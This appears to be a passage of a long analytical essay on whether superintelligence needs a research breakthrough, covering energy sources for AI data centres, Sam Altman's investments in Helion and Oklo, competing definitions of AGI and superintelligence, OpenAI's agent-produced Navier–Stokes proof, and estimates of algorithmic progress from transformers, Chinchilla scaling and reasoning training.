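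Helion has made progress on funding and permits. In June 2026 the Washington health department granted it licences covering radioactive materials and radioactive emissions to the air. These clear the way to build the part of the plant that houses the generator, according to Łysoń (2026) in *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę*. Helion also raised $465 million that month at a valuation of $15.5 billion (Proctor, 2026, *Helion Announces $465-Million Funding Round to Support Fusion Energy*). It added $35 million in September, and in October it lined up a potential federal award of $175 million to develop the chips that control its electrical pulses (Stiffler, 2026, *Fusion startup Helion lines up potential $175M CHIPS award*). Investors and officials are willing to back Helion, but their support isn't evidence that the physics works.

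Commonwealth Fusion Systems, Helion's main rival, has more money and a more conventional design. It is building a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that holds plasma in a strong magnetic field, and will use the heat from fusion to make electricity. Stronger magnets can greatly increase fusion power. In the Helios design, a different kind of magnetic machine, raising the limit on the field at the coils from 20 to 25 tesla would increase fusion power from 958 megawatts to 2.3 gigawatts.

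As of February 2026, Commonwealth planned to switch on its prototype, SPARC, in 2027. SPARC will not supply the grid. If it succeeds, a 400-megawatt plant called ARC, with the capacity of eight Orions, would follow near Richmond, Virginia, in the early 2030s.

Neither company's schedule would let fusion contribute noticeably to AI's electricity before 2030. The projected increase in data-centre demand by then equals about 59 gigawatts of constant supply, or nearly 1,200 Orions running continuously. Fusion could contribute more in the 2030s and later, but that depends on mass production as much as on physics.

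### Solar power with storage

Solar power needed no scientific breakthrough to become cheap. Between 2010 and 2025, the typical price of a solar panel fell from around $2 per watt to around 10 cents. Lithium-ion battery packs fell from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of storage to around $100. Manufacturers cut these prices through larger factories, better cells and many small savings.

A data centre needs power at night, though, so the price of a panel is a poor guide to the price of constant supply. To provide one kilowatt around the clock, a site in a sunny desert needs 4 kilowatts of panels if they average a quarter of their rated output. It also needs about 16 kilowatt-hours of batteries to cover the hours of weak or no sun.

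If a finished solar farm costs $1 per watt and installed batteries cost $200 per kilowatt-hour, the system costs $7,200. Those round figures include construction and other equipment as well as the panels and cells. Paying off the system over 20 years at 8% interest costs about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, before maintenance. In a cloudier place, where panels average 15% of their rated output, the cost rises to nearly 12 cents.

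For comparison, Sloan puts the US industrial electricity price at just above 8 cents in January 2024. So near-constant solar power is roughly competitive in good locations, but not radically cheaper than what companies already buy.

Complete independence from other sources would cost much more. Storing one additional day's electricity takes another 24 kilowatt-hours of batteries, which cost $4,800, more than all the panels at the desert site. Those batteries would sit unused most of the time, so backup from the grid or a gas turbine would usually be cheaper.

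Whether Altman's condition has been met depends on the starting date. A steady decline in prices was enough to make solar power and batteries radically cheaper than they were in 2010. But most of that decline had already happened when he spoke in January 2024, so he presumably wanted something cheaper still.

Altman backed Exowatt, a start-up whose units, each about the size of a shipping container, use sunlight to heat a block of material, store the heat and later turn it into electricity with an engine. Its chief executive, Hannan Parvizian, told Sloan in 2024 that one cent per kilowatt-hour was "very achievable". At the time nobody had used the technology on a commercial scale, and Raul Martynek, who runs the data-centre operator DataBank, did not expect such solutions to have any real impact for three to five years.

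A price of one cent would be a breakthrough, but it would matter less to AI than to most industries because computing equipment costs so much more than power. Over five years, paying one cent instead of eight would save the owner of an advanced AI data centre only 6% to 8% of what the site cost to build and equip.

### Fission

Fission plants run day and night and emit no carbon dioxide while operating. The physics is settled, so a breakthrough would be a way to build reactors much faster and more cheaply. When Altman wished the world would "embrace" fission, he was probably also thinking of public and political support.

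AI companies have embraced nuclear fission, mostly by turning to existing plants. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner had closed in 2019 and planned to restart in 2028. In October 2025 Google made a similar agreement for the 615-megawatt Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, with a restart planned for early 2029. Together the two reactors would cover about 2% of the expected growth in data-centre demand by 2030, and few other closed plants are in good enough condition to restart.

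Other deals add no electricity, because they rely on reactors that were already supplying other customers. Amazon bought a data centre beside a working nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 2024, and in June 2025 Meta agreed to buy the output of the Clinton plant in Illinois from 2027. Such contracts can still help by keeping an old reactor open.

Small reactors are the more ambitious option. A company could make many identical units in a factory instead of building each large plant as a separate project. But a small reactor loses the savings that come with size, so the company would have to make a great many to bring the price down.

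Oklo, which Altman chaired from 2015 until 2025, is developing reactors of this kind. In 2023 it expected to have its first running at Idaho National Laboratory by 2026 or 2027, using fuel recovered from older reactors. To matter for AI, Oklo would have to build many more. Jacob DeWitte, its chief executive, said that building one plant is "relatively easy" and that the fun part is working out how to build "hundreds or thousands".

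### Altman's financial interests

Altman's largest known energy investment is in Helion. He became its chairman in 2015 and invested $375 million in 2021, three-quarters of that year's $500 million funding round. GeekWire reported that Altman, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, confirmed that he owned about a third of Helion, a stake worth roughly $1.65 billion in late 2025. The June funding round raised the value of his stake to at least $4.1 billion, according to 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese account of Wall Street Journal reporting.

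His stakes in the other two companies are less clear. Oklo went public by merging with a company Altman had co-founded, and expected the deal to bring in $500 million. Altman was one of several investors who together put $20 million into Exowatt, a sum Martynek called "a pittance" compared with the problem.

Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 because OpenAI and Helion were exploring a partnership "at significant scale", according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026). He kept his shares and said he would take no part in negotiating any deal. The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion* notes that he had also left Oklo's board the year before.

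OpenAI's connection with Helion predates those talks. Altman testified that a 2024 agreement gave OpenAI an opportunity to buy power from Helion in future, but that OpenAI had never bought or received any. He also knew of a second agreement, from March 2026, but not its details. The plan reportedly under discussion that month would give OpenAI an eighth of Helion's output, amounting to 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035. According to BusinessGhana's *Helion in talks with OpenAi*, Helion would need 800 reactors by 2030 and another 7,200 by 2035. The 2030 target is not credible, because Helion's first reactor is now due to reach full power at the end of that year.

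Altman also proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, according to press reports cited in a letter to him from the House Oversight Committee (2026). The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. OpenAI refused but took rights to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, and Helion used those rights to attract other investors, according to Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment* (2026), a summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

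This is a serious conflict of interest. A promise from OpenAI to buy electricity can raise the value of Altman's Helion shares years before Helion generates any. He said he had stayed out of "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", but he could still have influenced the deals earlier. He was also Helion's chairman while spending much of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power. But PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee* reports that OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman had been "forthright" about his ties to other companies. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge later dismissed Musk's claims, but the case was about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a business and did not settle whether the Helion deals were proper.

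The conflict is much weaker evidence about whether Altman's claim in Davos was true. He stood to gain if people believed AI needed fusion, which is a good reason not to take his word for it. But he had backed Helion since 2015 and made his largest investment in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so he may well have invested because he already believed what he said in Davos. He also named cheaper solar power, which would compete with Helion, and OpenAI would benefit from cheap electricity whoever sold it.

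Altman's investments probably affected which solutions he emphasised. He did not list gas turbines or ordinary solar farms, which could be built sooner.

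## What would count as superintelligence

Whether superintelligence needs a research breakthrough depends on how it is defined. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, but they are not considered superintelligent because most definitions require a system to outdo people in many fields. Definitions differ on how many fields, and on whether the system must beat one expert, a whole profession, or an expert who also has AI's help.

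### Bostrom's three forms

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its best-known definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program doesn't qualify because it can only play chess. The definition doesn't specify how the system works inside, and Bostrom described three forms a superintelligence could take.

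A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a simulated human brain running 10,000 times as fast as a biological one. It could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many very general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing system. Companies and scientific communities already work this way on a smaller scale. They do best on problems they can divide into parts.

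A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter. Bostrom compared its advantage over humans to the advantage humans have over other animals. For example, a million chimpanzees would not work out calculus, even with unlimited time.

Bostrom also argued that any of these forms could eventually develop the technology to create the others. The differences between them matter most for what a system could do when it first appeared.

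### AGI and Google DeepMind's levels

AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence, and OpenAI alone has defined it in two ways. Its charter uses the test of "most economically valuable work", and the company has also written of "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, criticises both definitions. She argues that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that "smarter than humans" leaves open which humans and at what.

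Part of the confusion comes from treating intelligence as a single scale. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser separates how intelligent a system is from how general it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates narrow and general AI systems separately. Narrow systems do one kind of task, while general ones handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills.

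| Level | Performance compared with people | Narrow example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | The voice assistant Siri |
| 3. Expert | In the top 10% of skilled adults | The image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Virtuoso | In the top 1% of skilled adults | The Go program AlphaGo |
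| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

The 2023 paper "Levels of AGI" defines superintelligence as level 5 for a general system. It placed ChatGPT at level 1 and listed no general system at any higher level. To reach a level, a general system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, so it could be superhuman at mathematics and still rank as competent overall.

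Level 5 is a slightly lower standard than Bostrom's. A system would reach it by narrowly beating the best person at most cognitive tasks, whereas Bostrom required a large margin in virtually every field.

### Altman's two tests

In September 2025, Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt that AI might soon make "scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own". He said this would "start to feel like something we could properly call superintelligence" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*).

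The phrase "cannot make on their own" is ambiguous. It could describe a discovery that people had failed to make so far, one that would have taken them far too long, or one beyond human minds altogether. Read loosely, the test is very easy to pass. AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins, far more than laboratories could have worked out by experiment, but it can do little else. Even ordinary computers might qualify, since in 2013 the mathematicians Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used simulations to find a way an idealised fluid might break down, which they could hardly have done by hand.

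Altman's other test is much harder. He admitted on the Big Technology Podcast, as Windows Central reported, that "we've got it wrong with AGI, we never defined that", and he did not want to repeat the mistake with superintelligence. He suggested that a superintelligent system would do a better job than any person, even one with AI's help, as president of the United States, head of a major company or head of a very large scientific laboratory.

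A system could pass one of the two tests and fail the other. AlphaFold could not do a president's job, which requires judging character, bargaining with opponents and acting on poor information. A system that governed brilliantly might never discover anything that a human scientist could not.

Altman's test is stricter because it compares the system with people who have AI's help. For a period after computers had beaten the world chess champion, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone. A chess computer from that period would have passed a test against unaided people but failed Altman's.

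His test is also nearly impossible to run. Many of a president's decisions take years to show results, and nobody can rerun the same term with someone else in office. Simulated decisions would be easier to compare, but the judges would need to recognise a decision better than any they could have made themselves.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's agents proved that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can develop speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

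OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company ran the agents, using an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its new public model. Staff told some groups to look for a proof that flows always stay smooth and others to look for a breakdown. When nearly 100 agents settled a related question about frictionless fluids in about 50 hours, staff gave that result to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and added more agents. Later they used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Astra then spent 17 hours on a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

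The agents' speed and number mattered. If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time human work. The Navier–Stokes effort produced roughly 130 billion output tokens. Over those hours, each agent would have averaged about 40 tokens, or 30 words, per second, around twelve times as fast as people talk.

Mathematicians have surely spent more than 440 working years on Navier–Stokes since the 1930s, so the amount of labour cannot be the whole explanation. But the agents put centuries' worth of effort into a promising approach that only a few people had tried. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the proof relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed while most of their colleagues were using computer simulations. The two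 mathematicians stacked infinitely many well-behaved flows so that the combination broke down. This made the outside force too irregular for the prize problem, which required a smooth one, and the agents found a way to keep it smooth.

The smaller run is the best evidence that the individual agents were also very good. Nearly 100 agents worked for 50 hours, which is about 5,000 hours in total, or two and a half years of one person's work. A small team of human experts could put in that much time, yet mathematicians had failed for generations to solve the frictionless problem too. OpenAI launched the whole effort partly because its new model had suddenly improved, which suggests that the same number of weaker agents would not have been enough. Running Astra in equally large groups would be a good way to test this.

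An agent can match an excellent mathematician without being vastly smarter than one. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Martínez-Zoroa said it "would have been nice to do this ourselves", which doesn't suggest that the idea was beyond human reach. The run is better evidence of many agents working fast at the level of strong human experts than of quality superintelligence.

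It does show that a group of agents can outdo a whole profession on a particular problem. That is a far higher standard than beating one mathematician, though the agents used the profession's published work to do it. But it doesn't show a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which requires superior performance across many fields.

People also remained useful after the proof. Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*, records that in November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that fluids can break down with no outside force. This is stronger than the AI agents' result, because zero force is the smoothest force possible. If people working with AI can still go further than AI agents did with light human guidance, mathematics may not yet have passed the point chess eventually passed.

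### Superhuman on a screen, clumsy in a kitchen

A system that can outdo every living mathematician but cannot reliably cook a meal in a stranger's kitchen would be close to what existed in 2026. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* dates AI's ability to solve some of the hardest mathematical problems to around the middle of May. According to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, Altman called AGI very close in July but expected robots to need another two or three years for their equivalent of ChatGPT's arrival. Both of his statements can be true only if AGI does not require physical skill.

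Google DeepMind's levels exclude physical tasks, so the bad cook could still reach level 5. The charter's definition is harder to apply, because nursing, building and cooking are all economically valuable. If a system did all desk work but no manual work, whether it outperformed people at "most" economically valuable work could depend on whether that work is measured by wages or by hours. Desk work tends to pay better, so it makes up a larger share of wages than of hours worked.

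Moving well takes a good deal of thought, so an AI system that cooks badly may fall short in what Bostrom calls "cognitive performance". To check whether the problem is the AI or the robot it controls, a person and the AI could take turns controlling the same robot. If the person cooked better with it, the AI's weakness would lie in perception and planning, which are cognitive abilities. If neither could use the robot properly, its hardware would be at fault.

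Definitions that say "virtually all" or "nearly every" allow exceptions, so a single weakness of this kind would not rule out superintelligence. Several large weaknesses would, even if the system were brilliant at mathematics. Altman told Axios (2026) in September that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", which is well short of what these definitions require.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI

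OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, five days before it published the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying "I think we're there".

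Brockman was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He called AGI a "blurry thing" and said that one of the previous model, Astra or the next one would probably cross most people's threshold. He told Fortune (2026) that AGI had come in bits and pieces. OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise.

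Two days before the launch, Altman had dismissed AGI as "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" in a podcast interview that Sources published on 1 September. He had already called it "not a super-useful term" in the summer of 2025, according to Fortune (2025). He still used the term at a preview of Astra, where he said he expected the model to invent new things "in a way that matters" and called that "a very AGI-like thing". A year earlier he had associated AI's discoveries with superintelligence. Inventing something new is easier than discovering what no human could, but his thresholds for AGI and superintelligence had become similar.

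Brockman's main evidence was that Astra can operate a computer through the screen, as a person does, so it can use software that earlier models could not. He also pointed to its score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare AI with people. The foundation saw "meaningful progress towards generalisation" but did not claim that Astra was AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the benchmark measures only one part of intelligence. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

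Walsh is probably right about the eight-year-old, but that would not refute Brockman. The charter requires better performance at *most* economically valuable work, and a system can achieve that while failing at things children find easy. But Brockman's claim remains unproven, because neither computer use nor a benchmark score measures how much of the economy's work Astra does better than people. On Google DeepMind's scale, Astra might well count as a competent general system, which Morris and colleagues thought came closest to what many people had meant by AGI. The consultancy Forrester reached a similar verdict about AI in general in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, and complained that critics keep raising the bar for AGI towards superintelligence.

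OpenAI also risked little by making the announcement. AGI had once been a trigger in its contract with Microsoft, but Brockman said that it no longer was and that AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term, as Altman had said.

Brockman's interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after its training, whereas today's systems rely on written notes. Brockman replied that how a system remembers and whether it is a transformer (the network design behind today's language models) are details, so long as it learns and adapts as people would expect. Brockman's approach of judging a system by what it can do is better for this purpose because it leaves open whether superintelligence needs a research breakthrough. Defining superintelligence by a mechanism that current models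 lack would make a breakthrough necessary by definition.

### Which definitions put superintelligence close

If Altman's discovery test is read loosely, superintelligence had already arrived by September 2026, because the Navier–Stokes agents had settled a question that people had failed to answer in 90 years. If he meant discoveries that people could never make, the proof does not qualify, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that a discovery was beyond people.

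Speed superintelligence looks close for some kinds of work but distant overall. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, told Musser that Astra does only things he could do himself, but faster. But a speed superintelligence must be able to do everything a human mind can, and running a system faster does not give it abilities it lacks.

Collective superintelligence is nearer than it was before OpenAI ran 10,000 agents together. Mathematics suits such groups unusually well, because agents can divide a problem and test one another's arguments. Bostrom's definition also covers fields such as diplomacy, where more agents may produce more opinions without producing better answers. Large groups are also expensive to run, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing bill for the mathematics effort at several million dollars.

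Level 5 on Google DeepMind's scale is further away, since a general system would have to beat the best people at most cognitive tasks, including many where AI has not been shown to lead as it does in mathematics. Altman's presidential test is at least as demanding. Quality superintelligence in nearly every field is the most distant, because the system would have to be vastly smarter than the best human experts. Even the Navier–Stokes proof was a step those experts could recognise as the next one.

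## What counts as a research breakthrough, and what past ones contributed

Someone who says that superintelligence requires a research breakthrough may mean that AI companies cannot build it without one. Or they may mean only that a breakthrough would make it arrive sooner, or that researchers will probably make one along the way. Similarly, a traveler can walk from Paris to Rome without needing a train, but a train is faster, and almost everyone who makes the trip takes one or flies.

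The value of past breakthroughs suggests that another would help, and if breakthroughs have come often, it is reasonable to expect one on the way to superintelligence. Neither point shows that a breakthrough is necessary. That would require evidence that existing methods will stop improving short of superintelligence, or that pushing them that far would cost more than anyone can pay.

A breakthrough is also a single idea. If a hundred small improvements together produced the same gain as a breakthrough would, superintelligence would have required a lot of research but no breakthrough.

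### Measuring an idea in compute

Researchers compare large and small ideas by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one's result. If an old method takes 10²⁴ operations (single additions or multiplications) to reach a certain score and a new method takes 10²³, the new method has a gain of 10.

Ten independent improvements of 26% each would multiply to 1.26¹⁰, or about a tenfold gain, as much as that one idea. In practice, small improvements overlap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested a set of changes to language models one at a time. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9. With the same degree of overlap, the ten 26% improvements would give a combined gain of about a factor of 5.

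*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that AI companies often find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and "every once in a while very large ones (~10x)". The compute used for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, so a 1.2x gain equals about six weeks of that growth and a 10x gain equals about 17 months.

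About a tenfold gain from one idea is a sensible threshold for a breakthrough, because a company that already uses all the compute it can get cannot quickly increase it tenfold. But a company that could wait 17 months would not strictly need the idea.

### From LSTMs to the transformer

Before 2017 the leading language systems were recurrent networks, such as the LSTM ("long short-term memory"). A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time. After each token, it computes a new summary of the text so far from the previous summary and that token. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that this is slow to train because the network cannot compute the hundredth summary until it has the ninety-ninth. Extra chips would mostly be idle. The network also has to preserve information from the start of a long text through every later update.

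*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the running summary. Its network, the transformer, computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It scores how relevant the other tokens are by multiplying the token's query with each of their keys. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to average the values. In "The dog chased the cat until it got tired", the token "it" might draw heavily on "dog". A layer of the network can do this for every token at once, because no token's result depends on another's. But the network compares every pair of tokens, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons.

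Earlier systems had already combined this mechanism, attention, with recurrent networks. The new idea was that attention was enough without them. Vaswani and colleagues' larger model beat the best earlier English-to-German system by two points on a standard translation score, using less than a third of the compute. For English to French, it slightly beat the previous best with about a fiftieth of the compute.

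The transformer's gain over LSTMs depends on how much compute both use. Gundlach and colleagues trained small networks of each kind and found a gain of 7.9 at an easy target and 29 at a harder one. Each tenfold increase in compute removed about 19% of the transformer's avoidable error but only 14% of the LSTM's, so the gain grew with compute. Extending those trends gives a gain of about 77 at 2017 compute levels and 352 at 2023 levels. An earlier statistical estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) was much lower, at 7.2, with a range from 3.3 to 45.7.

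By most of these estimates, the transformer was a breakthrough. They probably undervalue it, because they are based on operations and not time. An LSTM processes tokens one after another, so a company that gave it hundreds of times more compute would still have had to wait. According to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Altman imagines a future gain "as big" as transformers were over LSTMs.

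### Balancing model size and data

A company with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most extra compute into size. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times as much text.

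In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to check the result from Kaplan's team. In one set of experiments, they fixed the compute and looked for the model size with the lowest error. They concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. Kaplan's team had relied mostly on very small models. It had also used the same training schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule suited to their length.

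Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice by training a large model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as an existing model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad set of exam questions, more than seven points above Gopher.

Ho and colleagues put the gain at between 2 and 4, and Gundlach and colleagues at 3.7 for 2023, so this was a valuable correction but not a breakthrough. There is some case for counting it as one, because the old advice wastes more compute as scale grows. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the gain would pass 10 at around 10²⁴ operations. But following Kaplan's advice that far would have meant training a model of more than a trillion parameters on about 140 billion tokens, less than half of what Gopher had, and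 somebody would probably have tried more text instead.

Companies no longer follow Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they train smaller models on much more text than the ratio suggests, because small models are cheaper to run.

### Training models to reason

OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, but the Chinese company DeepSeek gave a much fuller public account of how to train one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by taking an ordinary model trained to predict text and improving it with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, and training makes successful behaviour more likely.

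For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program checked the final answers and rewarded the correct ones. DeepSeek then subtracted the group's average reward from each reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards varied. If 4 of the 16 attempts were right, each correct one would score about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, ignoring a second reward for using the right format. Training made the tokens in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely, with limits on how far the model could change at once. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step.

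Nobody showed the model how to reason during this stage. Attempts in which it checked its work or tried another approach were more likely to end in a correct answer, so they became more common, and its answers grew much longer. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match the later o1 on a test of graduate-level science. Comparisons of other models gave gains of roughly 10 times, though the estimates for one group of Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 times. About half the benefit came from the new training and half from letting the model think for longer, so some of the compute moved from training to use. One Claude model wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens when it used extended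 thinking.

Reasoning was therefore a breakthrough for mathematics and other problems whose answers a program can check, but it helped much less elsewhere. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and scores on a creative writing test barely improved.

This breakthrough depended on the scaling that came before it, and the method would have been nearly useless a few years earlier. If all 16 attempts at a problem are wrong, they get the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning started to work partly because language models had become good enough to succeed sometimes.

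### How much came from a few ideas

Ho and colleagues made the first large-scale estimate of algorithmic progress in language models, meaning improvements that reduce the compute needed for a given result. They recorded the size, training text, date and text-prediction accuracy of 231 models from 2012 to 2023, and fitted a formula that allowed parameters and text to become more useful each year. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

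That rate, extended from 2014 to 2023, gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. The compute used grew about a million-fold over the same period, so scaling contributed more. Ho and colleagues warned that they had not observed even a 10,000-fold gain between any two models in their data. Their method also could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better text.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where such a large gain could have come from. They switched off modern components of a small transformer, such as the way it encodes word order, and measured how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than half the compute. Only the gains from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction increased much as compute grew. At 2023 compute levels, they estimated a 352-fold gain from the transformer, 3.7-fold from the correction and 2.6-fold from everything else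 they counted, which multiply to about 3,360-fold.

Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues used logarithms to divide the credit. Of the progress they could explain, the transformer accounts for 72% and the Chinchilla correction, which arguably fixed a mistake, for about 16%, making a total of about 88%.

The 88% figure rests on a very long extrapolation. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips, and the largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations. The 2023 estimate is for a model with about 100,000 times as much compute. If the difference between the transformer's and the LSTM's rates of improvement were 25% larger or smaller, the total gain could range from 485 to 35,860. The two changes still account for most of the gain across that range, so the finding that a few changes matter most is more reliable than the percentage.

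Small improvements can add up. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), analysed a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible. Together, the contestants made training about 30 times faster, almost entirely by using fewer operations. In the medium-sized version, most records beat the previous one only modestly. The total speed-up is well above the threshold for a breakthrough, but no single idea produced it. The contest's organiser says that some of the tricks would not work on larger models.

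Better training text may have mattered more than either kind of algorithmic idea since 2019. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models using many combinations of public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer text gave a 12.0-fold gain and newer designs a 3.7-fold gain. These gains also overlap, since multiplying them gives 44, but Patel and Han estimate a 1.57-fold gain a year from both changes together, which is only about 15-fold over six years.

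Patel and Han think many new designs mattered mainly because they kept very large training runs from failing or becoming impossibly slow, a benefit that tests on small models cannot measure. Small models also benefit more from carefully chosen text than large ones do, because they have less room for what they learn.

Estimates of the overall rate differ enormously, partly because researchers measure different things:

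| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Compute needed to predict text equally well, 2012–2023 | About 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, estimated from known changes | About 2.1 |
| Gundlach | Compute needed to train a small model on fixed data | About 1.6 |
| Patel and Han | Compute small models need for equal scores on easy tests, 2019–2025 | 1.57 |
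| *The Price of Progress* | Efficiency of running open models | About 3 |

Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that similar figures don't necessarily confirm one another, because training and running a model can become more efficient for different reasons. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the efficiency gain at 16 to 60 times a year for developers catching up with a capability that others have already reached. These developers have an easier job because they can train on a stronger model's output. DistilBERT, an early model trained this way, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the training compute.

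Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence again in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess was that efficiency across all stages of training rose tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 50 times. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy". He also noted that a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, though their designs do not look that different.

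### What a compute figure cannot show

A rate of progress can also depend on the model chosen for comparison. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", a transformer divided into parts, only a few of which process each token. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of such models, trained with ever more compute, would appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs. Their gain over ordinary transformers of the same date would always be a factor of 2, so by that comparison annual progress would be zero. The 63% comes from using the transformer, an old idea, at ever larger scales, with nothing new invented during the series.

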